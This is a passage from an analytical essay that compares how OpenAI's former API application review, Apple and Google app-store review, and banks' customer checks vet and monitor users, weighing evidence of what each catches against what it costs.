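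Four months later, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reviewed nearly two years of the API. The company said it had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. It had mainly expected influence operations (organized efforts to spread misleading political content) and malware written with Codex, its programming model, and had designed its guidelines and detection around those fears. It then found a much wider range of abuse, including spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. It took longer to act on abuse for which it had no clear policy.

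OpenAI had also misjudged the risk from long text. People running earlier influence operations had written long, misleading articles by hand, so the company limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once. This restricted developers with honest uses for long text, but OpenAI's pilot study of longer output found that the limits had little effect on policy violations. The company came to think that short posts, which make misleading content look popular, might be the greater danger. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* still recommends limiting output, but as advice to developers, along with making users log in.

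OpenAI learned both of these things by watching people use the model. A reviewer could hardly have learned them from applications, because a medical spammer would not describe his plans on the form. This is a serious argument for monitoring even where vetting works well, since a provider that only vets cannot find out that it is asking the wrong questions.

The production review lasted until March 2023, by which time OpenAI had also ended the waitlist for DALL·E, its image generator. In *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, OpenAI listed the removal of the review among changes developers had asked for, and said better automated monitoring had made it possible. The company gave reporters another reason, that "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved during the vetting process", according to Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps*. Greg Brockman,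 OpenAI's president, added that the company had been working out how to become "super friendly to developers".

OpenAI gave no figures for how much misuse the improved monitoring caught, or how quickly. It also announced that it would keep API data for only 30 days by default, with stricter options for some customers. This was good for privacy but limited what an investigator could later look up. If OpenAI had discovered another case like AI Dungeon after nine months, it would have had records of only the last 30 days.

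The volume of text had made some automation unavoidable. VentureBeat reports that GPT-3 was already producing 4.5 billion words a day in March 2021. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so reading everything would have taken 37,500 people. A small team could review 300 applications, but that job was about to grow. The model OpenAI released in March 2023 cost a tenth as much to use as its existing GPT-3.5 models, so many more developers could afford to build on it and spammers could afford to generate more text.

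### What a high approval rate can mean

Whether to drop the review and spare applicants the wait depends on more than the approval rate. Nearly everyone can pass in very different situations, and the review is far more useful in some of them than in others.

Perhaps very few developers had harmful uses in mind. Alternatively, the review may have deterred those who did from applying, or it may have missed them. The table gives an invented example of each possibility. In all three, developers submit 1,000 applications and OpenAI approves 950.

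| | Few applications are harmful | The review deters harmful ones | The review misses harmful ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful applications submitted | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmful applications refused | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Harmless applications refused | 42 | 42 | 40 |
| Harmful applications never submitted | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Harmful applications live with the review | 2 | 2 | 90 |
| Harmful applications live without it | 10 | 100 | 100 |

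If few applications are harmful, ending the review lets through eight more harmful ones. If the review had been deterring people, ending it lets through 98 more. If the review had been missing most of the harmful applications, ending it adds only ten, but the provider already has 90 harmful products running and urgently needs better monitoring. Someone who knew only that 95 percent of applications had passed could not tell which of these situations OpenAI was in.

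The review may also have improved the products that passed. OpenAI told developers in advance that it looked for filters, restrictions on users and limits on topics. Some developers may have added a filter to get approved, as OpenAI wanted, but the number of approvals doesn't show how often this happened.

The hundreds of malicious actors OpenAI had stopped by March 2022 got in while the production review was in force, and for all but the last few months of that period there was also a waitlist. So the checks let some harmful people through. The API had tens of thousands of developers, so if each of these actors was a separate developer, the malicious share could have been anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent. That range is too wide to help much in deciding whether vetting is worthwhile. And many of the actors may not have been developers at all, but users of someone else's approved product, like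 whoever ran the Reddit bot.

OpenAI could have let a random tenth of applications launch without review and compared their violations with those of the rest. This would have measured how much harm the reviewers were catching or correcting, but not how much the review deterred, because people who expected to be refused would still not have applied. A provider can observe deterrence only after announcing that the review is over, and OpenAI made that announcement in March 2023 together with a new model and much lower prices. Even a sharp rise in abuse afterward would have been hard to attribute to the missing review.

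Most developers who waited for a decision were approved, so nearly all of the delay fell on people OpenAI was willing to serve. A company trying to attract developers had good reason to care about that delay. But the approval rate isn't evidence that the review prevented little harm. OpenAI has since gone back to vetting customers for some of its more sensitive capabilities.

### When the approved applicants got the files

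Meta also tried limiting a model to approved applicants, but it let them download the model's files. In February 2023 it released LLaMA, a language model, to researchers, whom it said it would approve case by case, CyberScoop reports. Within days somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and the files spread across the internet.

In June, two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They asked how many researchers had received the files, how Meta had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering an API instead. The number of recipients matters because any one of them can leak the model to everybody else, so vetting has to be almost perfect to protect widely shared files. If each recipient had only a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the model, whether on purpose or through carelessness, the chance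 of at least one leak would be 63 percent with 1,000 recipients and 95 percent with 3,000.

OpenAI's vetting was also far from perfect, but OpenAI could still cut off Rohrer's access and make Latitude filter its game. Meta could do neither to someone who had downloaded LLaMA from a stranger. Hawley and Blumenthal pointed out that LLaMA would write a message posing as someone's son in trouble and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. Meta had no way to correct this in the leaked copies.

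Downloadable models also weakened OpenAI's checks, because developers who disliked its rules could switch to other models. Rohrer had connected Project December to GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, before he lost access to GPT-3. Latitude changed its main supplier. Fortune interviewed 18 AI developers and founders and reported that Meta's release of Llama had accelerated a market in uncensored AI services, some of which offer sexual role-play with child characters. Even if OpenAI had kept its production review after March 2023, it could have prevented only harms that developers could not cause with a downloadable model.

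## How much does app-store review catch, and what gets past it?

OpenAI's production review covered a few hundred applications, and the company published little about what its reviewers caught. App stores have a much longer record. Apple opened its App Store in 2008, reviews every app before anyone can download it, and publishes yearly counts of what it rejects and removes.

### From enrollment to removal

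A developer first has to enroll with Apple, which refused more than 138,000 enrollments in 2025, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). Enrolled developers sign each app with a certificate, which lets Apple trace malware to an account and lets iPhones reject code from unknown sources.

When a developer submits an app to Apple, software examines it before a person does. MacRumors' *Apple Rejected Approximately 35% of Apps Submitted to App Store* (2021) describes the process using documents from a court case. A tool called Mercury reads the app's files and checks its keywords, its in-app purchases and the special permissions it claims. Mercury also runs the app to see how it uses the battery, the phone's files, the camera and the microphone. A human reviewer then checks that the app matches its description and asks only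 for access it plausibly needs. For example, a tic-tac-toe game that asks for health data may fail. In 2021 Apple said it finished 96 percent of its reviews within 24 hours.

Apple also reviews every update, including bug fixes. If it rejects an app, the developer can fix and resubmit it, dispute the rejection with the reviewers, or appeal. Apple can later remove an app it has approved or close the developer's account, and the developer can appeal those decisions too.

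The table gives the main totals from Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*.

| Apple's App Store in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 9,100,620 |
| Submissions rejected | 2,093,244 (23 percent) |
| Submissions approved after rejection | 387,087 |
| Apps removed | 166,899 |
| Apps removed for fraud | 90,608 |
| Apps removed because they were outdated | 72,271 |
| Appeals against removal | 26,305 |
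| Apps restored after an appeal | 423 |
| Developer accounts closed | 193,035 |

Apple approved and later closed more developer accounts than it refused at enrollment. Nearly all of the closures were for fraud.

### Most rejections have little to do with fraud

About 65 percent of Apple's two million rejected submissions broke a rule on performance, the section that covers apps that crash, are unfinished or have inaccurate descriptions. Only 7 percent broke a rule on safety, although Apple presents the rejections as a defense against malicious software. These shares overlap because a submission can break several rules. The category closest to fraud, which covers submissions that copied other apps, were spam or misled users, accounted for 371,000 rejections, or 18 percent. Apple also rejected 22,000 submissions for hidden or undocumented features.

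Apple's rejection totals count submissions rather than apps. If Apple rejects an unfinished game three times and then approves it, the total rises by three even though customers can download the game. The totals also don't separate developers who fixed a problem from those who persuaded Apple that there was none.

Apple's rejection rate has fallen. Between 2017 and 2019, Apple received about five million submissions a year and rejected around a third of them. In 2025 it received 9.1 million, a surge it attributes to AI tools for writing apps, and rejected 23 percent. The rate may have fallen because those tools produce fewer apps that crash, or because reviewers are less thorough when they have more apps to review.

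TestFlight, which developers use to give unfinished apps to testers, may offer a better view of malicious activity. In 2025 Apple blocked more than 2.5 million TestFlight submissions over fraud or security concerns, more than the store rejected for all reasons combined. Some of those were probably repeat attempts by the same people, so the number of malicious developers could be far smaller.

These numbers exclude frauds that Apple never noticed. To estimate how many there are, somebody would have to thoroughly investigate a random sample of approved apps.

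### Why a low restoration rate doesn't mean few mistakes

Apple restored 423 apps after 26,305 appeals, or 1.6 percent. Like Anthropic's count of overturned bans, this figure leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed, and there was only about one appeal for every six removals. Apple decided every appeal itself. It attributes the low restoration rate to the fact that most appeals concern apps it removed for fraud or illegality. People who run frauds have little to lose by appealing, while an honest developer with a small app may not bother.

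A restoration doesn't always mean that Apple made a mistake. EU law requires Apple to report on a separate complaint system for businesses. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* lists 48 complaints in the year to July 2025. Apple upheld its decision in 43 of them. In three of the other five, the developer had supplied information to address a violation, so the original decision may well have been right. In the remaining two, Apple investigated and found evidence for keeping accounts it had planned to close.

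Over five years, Apple reversed 22 of 211 decisions through this system, or about 10 percent. That is six times the rate for ordinary removal appeals, probably because developers who take the trouble to file a formal complaint have better cases. The gap suggests that reversal rates depend heavily on who appeals, which is a reason to be cautious about the appeal figures that AI companies publish.

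### Apps that change after approval

In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps whose developers had changed them after approval in order to commit financial fraud. Apple gives the example of an app it approved as a puzzle or a calculator. If Apple counts these apps among its 90,608 removals for fraud, as seems likely, they make up about two-thirds of that total.

Developers can make this switch because much of what an app displays can come from their servers. A server can send a working calculator while Apple is reviewing the app and a fake investment page a month later, without the developer submitting an update. Apple's contract forbids this, but reviewers would see only the calculator, however long they tested it. At the trial that produced the documents on Apple's review process, the judge found that Apple had limited ability to prevent "Jekyll and Hyde" apps, though she noted that newer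 tools might partly address the problem.

The 59,000 removals equal about 2.7 percent of the 2.17 million apps in the store. Apple doesn't say how long these fraudulent apps were in the store before it removed them, or how many people lost money. An app that cheated customers for a year counts the same as one Apple caught in an hour, so the total can't be used to measure how quickly Apple detects fraud.

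### Twelve minutes per submission

The trial came from a lawsuit that Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, filed in 2020 over Apple's control of app distribution and the commission it charges. MacRumors reports that Apple had 500 human reviewers for about 100,000 submissions a week. That is 200 per reviewer, or 12 minutes each in a 40-hour week. In 2025 Apple received about 175,000 submissions a week, which would leave the same 500 people about seven minutes for each. Apple may have hired more reviewers, though, and it says AI now helps them find suspicious apps.

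Apple's former head of app review put the error rate at about 15 percent in 2015, which the judge called relatively small. On 100,000 submissions a week, that would be 15,000 mistakes. Many of these would presumably be trivial, but reviewers also missed a game about school shootings. Trystan Kosmynka, a senior Apple manager, wrote in an email that he was "dumbfounded" that they had missed it.

The judge nevertheless concluded that human review makes iPhones safer, mainly because it catches apps that trick people. An operating system can stop an app from opening someone's photos without permission, but it can't detect that a supposed dating app is requesting the photos in order to lock them and demand a ransom. A person who compares the app with its description has a better chance of noticing. Epic pointed to scams that had passed review, but the judge replied that examples alone couldn't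 establish how many scams there would be without review. The same objection applies to Apple's millions of rejections, because there is no unreviewed store to compare them with.

Apple's critics often propose hiring more reviewers, but Johnson (2026) argues in *The Mythical App Store Reviewer Month* that this wouldn't work. He also calculates that the 371,000 misleading or copied submissions come to about 14 a week for each of 500 reviewers, and calls that number inexcusably low. The low number is weak support for his criticism, because reviewers who catch few scams may be missing many or may be receiving few. The same ambiguity made OpenAI's high approval rate hard to interpret.

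Johnson's comparison with Apple Arcade, Apple's subscription game service, is more convincing. Pixel Envy's *The Mythical App Store Reviewer Month* quotes him as saying that nobody worries about scams there. Apple chooses the games in Arcade, but it admits anything to the App Store that doesn't break a rule. Choosing works far better against fraud, but a store that chose its apps this way could never offer two million of them.

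Courts elsewhere have doubted that review justifies keeping out rival stores. According to Banco Chambers' *Federal Court delivers judgment in Epic Games v Apple and Google litigation*, an Australian judge accepted in August 2025 that Apple and Google had legitimate security interests but found that the benefits didn't outweigh the harm to competition. That October a British tribunal went further and held that competition was more likely than Apple's restrictions to deliver the benefits Apple claimed, according to PLC Magazine's *Collective proceedings regime* (2025), which the claimant's lawyers wrote. Both rulings concern Apple's power to exclude other stores, and a store can review its own apps without that power.

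### Scams among the top-grossing apps

In 2021 the *Washington Post* tested Apple's app review by examining the 1,000 highest-earning apps on a single day, and judged 18 of them to be scams. The research firm Appfigures estimated that the 18 had taken in $48 million during their time in the store, according to SC Magazine. Apple removed two-thirds of them after the *Post* flagged them.

Most of the scams were technically simple. Slashdot's *Is Apple's App Store Teeming With Scams?* quotes the *Post*'s examples. Customers of several VPN apps, which are supposed to protect a user's data, complained that the apps falsely warned them of a virus in order to sell them software they didn't need. Another app charged $4.99 a week to read QR codes, which the iPhone's camera does for free. Some apps posed as Amazon or Samsung products. A reviewer could have recognized most of these tricks without special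 tools.

The 1.8 percent figure covers only the 1,000 top-earning apps, so it can't be applied to the whole store. The sample leaves out the many scams that make little money and may include an unusually large share of those that succeed. The figure also depends on the *Post*'s judgment of what counts as a scam, which can be disputed for something like an overpriced QR reader that works. Still, the count shows that Apple missed some scams that were visibly earning a lot of money. Apple collected a commission on those scams, and a company that relies on its own review has less reason to scrutinize apps that earn it money.

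App-store review can make a scam more persuasive. In *6th June 2021*, Willison (2021) describes paying $19 for a TV remote app called "Smart Things" while looking for Samsung's SmartThings. He assumed that Apple's reviewers would never let such an obvious imitation through, so he took it for the real one.

### Google Play against other Android stores

Android phones can install apps from many sources, so researchers can compare a store that screens apps with others that screen less or not at all. Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2020), in *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, studied 12 million phones whose owners used a security company's software and had agreed to share data. The logs cover June to September 2019 and record which apps each phone had and, in most cases, which program had installed them. The researchers looked up 4.6 million app files on VirusTotal, a service that runs files past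 many antivirus products. They called a file unwanted if at least four products flagged it. The term covers both malware and nuisances such as aggressive advertising.

By that standard, at least one unwanted app appeared on 18 percent of the phones during the four months. To compare sources, the researchers used the 412 million installations whose installing program they could identify with the most confidence.

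| Source | Share of all installations | Share of unwanted installations | Unwanted share of the source's app files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Programs from phone makers and carriers | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Web browsers | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.8% |

Google Play was the safest large source of apps, but it also delivered two-thirds of all the unwanted ones because people installed so many apps from it. An AI provider with good checks can likewise account for a large share of misuse if most of the market uses it.

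The share of unwanted apps varied widely among the other stores. It was 0.7 percent in Amazon's, nearly as low as in Google's, and 11.7 percent in Huawei's. Kotzias and colleagues describe other stores as about five times riskier than Google Play on average, but that ratio counts every distinct file once, however many people installed it. The shares of installations in the table imply that an app installed from another store was about 2.4 times as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play. This second ratio is closer to the risk a user runs.

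Google's reviewers account for only part of the gap. Developers who want to spread malware may avoid Google Play because they expect to fail there, which is still an effect of review. But the stores also serve different countries and kinds of users, and the phones in the study were mostly in North America, Europe, India and Japan. The absolute rates are probably too low, since the researchers treated the 87 percent of files they couldn't look up as harmless.

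The study also describes an honest developer spreading malware. CamScanner, a popular scanning app on Google Play, contained a program called Necro that secretly installs other software. CamScanner's developers said Necro came with a component from an outside advertising company. The study found Necro on 680,000 phones, though not all of them got it from CamScanner. A check on the app's developers would have found nothing wrong, because they weren't the attackers.

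No comparison of this quality exists between Apple's and Google's app review. Fortune (2016) reported that Apple checked apps before they went on sale, while Google often checked them afterward. The two sides at the Epic trial disagreed about whether Android was less secure, and the judge declined to settle the question. Even a difference in malware wouldn't show which method of review was better, because the two systems also differ in how tightly they confine a running app.

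### Google starts checking developers outside its store

Kotzias and colleagues noticed that some developers of unwanted apps spread their products over many Google Play accounts. If Google closed one account, the apps on the others stayed in the store. Developers who distributed apps outside Google Play didn't need an account with Google.

Google is starting to require Android developers to prove their identity and register their apps, even if they distribute them only on their own website. Forsythe (2026), who manages app safety for Android, writes in *Android developer verification* that the purpose is to stop malicious developers from hiding behind anonymity. A program on the phone checks whether an app belongs to a verified developer. Google doesn't review what an app does if it is distributed only on the developer's website, so detecting harmful behavior in these apps is left to other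 defenses.

Google's main evidence is that malware is 90 times more prevalent among apps from outside sources than on Google Play, a figure daily.dev repeats in its summary of Google's March 2026 announcement. That is far above anything in the 2019 study, where browser downloads had about six times Google Play's share of unwanted files. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the study also counted advertising nuisances, which are common everywhere. If Google counted malware with the scanner it uses to screen its own store, the ratio would also make Google Play look safer than it is, because Google would already have removed anything the scanner recognizes.

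Google opened verification to all developers in March 2026. The verification rule took effect on September 30 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) reports that Google will extend it worldwide in January 2027. Forsythe writes that by June, registered apps made up nearly all installations from Google Play and a large majority of those from elsewhere. Most of the burden therefore falls on a small group of developers.

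People can still install an app from an unverified developer, but they have to connect the phone to developer tools or go through several steps and wait 24 hours. The wait presumably works best against scammers who talk victims through an installation over the phone, since they would have to keep up the deception until the next day. According to Help Net Security's *Android developers just got a new verification layer*, students and hobbyists can get limited accounts to distribute their apps on a small scale.

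Critics of Android's new sideloading rules object mainly that Android's appeal was the freedom to install anything from anywhere. Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, concludes that Google still allows this but is deliberately making it harder. The loss of anonymity seems to me more serious than the inconvenience.

A developer whose app helps people get around censorship has good reason not to give a large company their passport, and governments put pressure on app stores. Apple removed 2,045 apps at governments' demand in 2025, 1,213 of them in Russia.

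Identity checks also have limits, since Apple closed 193,000 accounts in a year despite checking developers at enrollment. Verification should still make it harder for a banned developer to return. Because Google's rollout is staggered, researchers can measure the effect of verification by comparing malware in the first four countries with malware in similar countries where the rule doesn't yet apply. That comparison will get much harder in January, when the rule applies everywhere.

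### How far the comparison with AI models goes

An app is a file that a reviewer can run, and the developer's signature ensures that customers receive the same file. Most apps also do only a few things, so a short test of a calculator app reveals most of what it can do. A provider vetting a customer for access to a general AI model can't test the customer's use in this way, because it depends on requests the customer hasn't written yet. Once approved, an API customer can change how they use the model by typing a different request, whereas a fraudster who wants to change a calculator app after approval needs a server and a way to hide the change from reviewers.

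A single-purpose product built on a model is closer to an app. A reviewer can try to make a tool for writing product descriptions produce something else, much as OpenAI's production review considered how open-ended an application was. But the developer usually keeps the tool's instructions to the model on a server and can rewrite them the day after approval. The provider has to repeat the tests or monitor the traffic to catch such changes.

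Apple's Enterprise Program resembles the way AI providers vet organizations. Apple checks a company, then lets it distribute apps to its own employees without reviewing each one. Apple said at the Epic trial that people had used the program to spread malware, though it gave no specifics. Employers rarely want to attack their own staff, which limits the danger. Customers who misuse AI usually target strangers, so approving an organization offers less protection.

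Monitoring is easier for an AI provider than for Apple in one respect, since Apple can't see most of what happens inside an app on somebody's phone. But the victims of a bad app are Apple's customers, who know which app cheated them and can report it, ask for a refund or leave an angry review, as the VPN apps' customers did. The victims of a model's misuse often aren't the provider's customers, so the provider has to find much more of the misuse itself.

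The iPhone's operating system also limits what an app can do even if a reviewer wrongly approves it, for example by asking the user before the app can open the camera. An AI provider can similarly restrict which tools a model may use for a customer, or block certain answers for everyone. These limits apply even if the provider misjudged the customer.

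## What do banks' customer checks achieve, and what do they cost?

Apple reviews apps mainly to protect its own customers, whereas banks check their customers mainly to protect other people. A drug dealer who deposits his earnings does the bank no harm and may be a profitable client. Similarly, an AI provider's worst users tend to hurt strangers. Governments have required bank checks for decades, and researchers have tested them by posing as customers.

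Banks' customer checks are mainly meant to catch money laundering, which means making the proceeds of crime look like honest income. They are also supposed to catch tax evasion, sanctions breaches and terrorist financing.

### From opening an account to reporting a customer

A bank starts with the know-your-customer check, which for a company includes identifying its beneficial owners, the people who really own or control it. In the United States, this duty comes from the Customer Due Diligence Rule, which the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) adopted in 2016. The bank can often ask only the company itself. Most US jurisdictions don't require a company to disclose its owners, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. A later law required many companies to report their owners to FinCEN, but the Trump administration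 has eliminated most of that reporting (Sanneh 2026, *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*).

Next, the bank finds out what the customer will use the account for and rates the risk. Someone who brings in a large amount of cash should face stricter checks, such as proving where the money came from. Once the account is open, the bank monitors the customer's transactions and compares them with what it expected. Under *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual from the FFIEC, a council of bank regulators, US examiners check that banks use each customer's risk profile as a baseline for spotting suspicious transactions.

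Suppose a bakery has told its bank to expect about $20,000 a month in card payments. One month it receives $300,000 from abroad and sends the money on the next day. That might be routine for a machinery importer, and the bank can tell that it's unusual for this customer only because it recorded what the bakery does when it opened the account. An employee looks into the payment and, if it still seems suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report with FinCEN. The bank doesn't have to prove a crime. It must also report cash transactions above $10,000, suspicious or not.

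Vetting and monitoring are therefore parts of one process at a bank, with vetting supplying the baseline for monitoring. An AI provider could use its application forms in the same way. If a security firm won approval to test its own servers and then began asking about a hospital's, the provider could notice the mismatch by checking the requests against the firm's application.

Banks have to keep their baseline information about customers accurate, but repeating every check is expensive. The US rule required banks to collect ownership information again each time a company opened another account. FinCEN has since made an exception, and on November 17, 2026, it proposed adding it to the rule. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) welcomes the change because asking the same customer the same questions achieves little. Banks must still update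 the information when the risk justifies it.

### Shopping for an anonymous company

A shell company has no real business, but it can hold a bank account and own property. Anyone can set one up online for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Most have lawful uses, but a criminal can hide behind one if nobody has recorded who owns it. Firms called corporate service providers create these companies for clients. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, says that authorities must be able to find the real owners. In practice, the firms therefore have to ask clients for identity documents.

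In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2012) tested whether they do. The researchers posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. In nearly all the emails, they asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed.

The researchers assigned different versions of the email at random. In the low-risk version, the consultant lived in a country such as Norway or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he lived in a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. In other versions, he cited the international rules, mentioned penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.

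A firm complied fully if it demanded a certified copy of a government photo ID. In 48 percent of replies, the firm offered a company without meeting that standard, and in 22 percent it asked for no identification at all. The table covers the international sample, which included only 63 US firms. The percentages are based on the researchers' counts.

| | Low-risk customer | Corruption risk | Terrorism risk |
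|---|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 1,118 | 429 | 425 |
| Emails that got no reply | 45% | 54% | 58% |
| Replies that demanded certified ID | 34% | 33% | 37% |
| Replies that demanded weaker ID | 30% | 30% | 26% |
| Replies that demanded no ID | 16% | 19% | 13% |
| Replies that refused the business | 20% | 18% | 24% |

The firms that replied treated all three customers much alike. The researchers write in their summary that these firms were less likely to demand certified documents from the corruption-risk customer, but that is true mainly as a share of emails. As a share of replies, the rates are 34 percent and 33 percent.

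Risk did affect whether firms replied. Firms were 13 percentage points less likely to answer the terrorism email than the low-risk one. The researchers assigned the emails at random, so the suspicious details probably caused the difference. But most of the non-replies had other causes. When the researchers sent a harmless question to firms that had never replied, about nine in ten didn't answer that either.

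On average, the low-risk customer would have to approach 11.5 firms before one offered him a company without requiring any ID, and the terrorism-risk customer would have to approach 18.5. A suspicious client who was refused therefore had to do little more than send another email. When thousands of firms check clients separately, 95 percent of them can turn a client away and he will still find one that accepts him. Someone who wants a leading AI model has far fewer companies to try.

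The results were worst in rich countries. On average, a customer had to approach 7.8 firms in developed countries, 12 in developing countries and 25 in tax havens. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) also found that firms in rich countries complied less than those in tax havens. In the separate US sample, about 42 percent of firms that replied asked for no ID, and only ten of 1,722 firms demanded certified documents.

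The United States did not license or regulate these firms, so its result mostly reflects a rule that nobody enforced. Several countries that did regulate them had near-perfect records. In the United States, offers without ID fell from 11.1 to 7.6 percent of emails when the email mentioned that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency, enforced disclosure. In other countries, mentioning penalties from FATF made no significant difference.

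The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021. By then, governments had promoted public registers of company owners, but the registers didn't require proof. One owner in the British register gave his name as Jesus Christ and his country of residence as Heaven. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) report in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* that the share of emails producing an offer without ID had risen from 8.7 to 10 percent. They call the comparison tentative because the second round covered a different pool of firms.

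### Do banks check more carefully?

Corporate service providers can be tiny firms, whereas banks have compliance departments and regulators, so the same researchers also tested banks. They set up 12 real shell companies, some in tax havens and others in countries with serious corruption, and tried to open bank accounts for them, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), an early draft, describes 15,563 emails to about 5,000 banks and branches, with replies to 22.7 percent of the emails.

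The published study, *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), found that banks barely distinguished high-risk companies from low-risk ones in whether they replied, offered an account or properly identified the owner. The amount of business on offer, which ranged from $500,000 to $30 million according to the draft, made no difference either. If banks had been acting out of greed, they would have been keener on companies offering more business. The researchers suggest that bank employees follow a routine that leaves little room for judging the individual customer.

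In 2019 David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, complained that prevention at banks too often "just becomes a tick-box process". A 2011 survey by the British regulator found that more than half of banks had skipped the extra checks they owed on high-risk customers, and some explained that the customers were "very nice".

The experiment tested only banks' first responses by email, and a bank may ask harder questions before it opens an account. But it also didn't test whether banks can recognize a forged passport, or a genuine customer who lends an account to criminals. Such a customer is particularly hard to detect by vetting, because the person and the passport are both real. In November 2024, FinCEN warned banks about a newer problem, fraud schemes that use deepfakes against financial institutions.

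FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) offers some indirect evidence of how often bad accounts get past customer checks. It describes a program for recovering stolen money, to which victims and their banks reported more than $362 million in thefts that year. The largest share of the frozen money came from business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically impersonates a supplier or a boss and asks for a transfer. Each transfer needs a receiving account, which some institution must have opened. The totals don't separate accounts under false names from accounts that real customers lent, sold or lost to thieves.

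### Millions of reports and few answers

US institutions, including banks, casinos and money transmitters, filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) counts 2.193 million from banks, savings associations and credit unions in calendar year 2025. Institutions also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions.

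Investigators can't follow up on every suspicious activity report, but it is hard to say how many they use. Law enforcement agencies largely don't collect that information, according to a GAO finding quoted in ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022). FinCEN's figures for five FBI programs allow a rough estimate. People the FBI was investigating appeared in about 20,000 reports in fiscal year 2025, or 0.4 percent of the number filed that year. The share that investigators use is presumably higher, because other agencies use the reports too and some become useful only years later.

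Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024) cites GAO's finding that agencies opened about 5.4 percent of cash reports through FinCEN's search portal between 2014 and 2023. That figure probably understates how much agencies use the reports, because they run most searches through their own systems. In fiscal year 2025, they made 61 million searches that way and only 2.5 million, or 4 percent of the total, through the portal.

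The share of monitoring alerts that are false is even harder to establish. A bank may never learn whether an employee was right to dismiss an alert, or whether a customer it reported was a criminal. An attorney writing in Adams & Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* says that many reports concerned conduct that was unusual but lawful, even though bank staff had judged those alerts worth reporting.

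Most alerts are probably false, as with any check for rare wrongdoing. If one customer in 1,000 launders money, and the software flags 80 percent of launderers and 2 percent of everyone else, 96 percent of its flags will be wrong. The bank also has good reason to report doubtful cases, because an unnecessary report takes some staff time, while missing a launderer may lead to a fine.

### How much criminal money does the system stop?

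Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) is the best-known attempt to measure the whole system. Pol estimates that criminals generate about $3 trillion a year and authorities intercept about $3 billion of it, or 0.1 percent. Compliance costs banks and other businesses more than $300 billion, a hundred times the amount recovered, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021).

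These numbers are very uncertain, and Pol warns that the data are poor and his findings not definitive. United Nations statistics from 2009 suggest that authorities intercept about 0.2 percent, Ledger Insights reports, while another of Pol's estimates is 0.05 percent. These estimates differ fourfold, but even the higher one is very small.

A more serious objection is that the system is meant to reduce crime, and money seized is a poor measure of that. If the checks discouraged 1 percent of profitable crime, they would prevent about $30 billion a year in criminal income, ten times what authorities seize, yet the share of criminal income intercepted would hardly change. OpenAI's production review was similarly hard to judge because nobody could count the people it deterred. Pol agrees that crime prevented is the right standard, but complains that governments never set a way to measure it.

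Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) summarizes a 2025 research review by Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter. They looked for signs of deterrence and found no evidence that laundering was declining or becoming more difficult or expensive. The price of laundering matters most here because, if the checks deterred criminals by making clean accounts hard to get, people who launder money for others should be able to charge more.

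This doesn't prove that checks can't deter crime, because many institutions didn't carry them out properly. Nazzari and Reuter point out that the United States left lawyers and real estate professionals out of the system. Almost every large US and Western European bank has paid fines for violations, some of which involved the board of directors. The fines seem to have had little effect on share prices and may have raised them. Banks have to police customers who make them money, and the review blames weak supervision for letting banks do this badly.

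### What the checks cost, and who loses an account

Nazzari and Reuter say the worldwide cost is "surely in the hundreds of billions of dollars". ECAEF's *Why anti-money laundering policies are failing*, an opinion piece, cites estimates of $274 billion in 2022, up from $214 billion in 2020. An article quoted by the Center for Freedom and Prosperity, an advocacy group, says banks such as HSBC and JPMorgan Chase can have more than 20,000 people in risk and compliance. These figures are only a guide to the scale, because many of those people work on risks other than laundering and critics of the rules have an interest in high numbers.

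By Pol's figures, compliance costs about a tenth of what criminals earn. If each dollar of criminal income did a dollar of harm, the system would have to prevent roughly 10 percent of profitable crime to cover its cost. A lower rate could be enough if the crimes it prevented were unusually harmful, as terrorism is.

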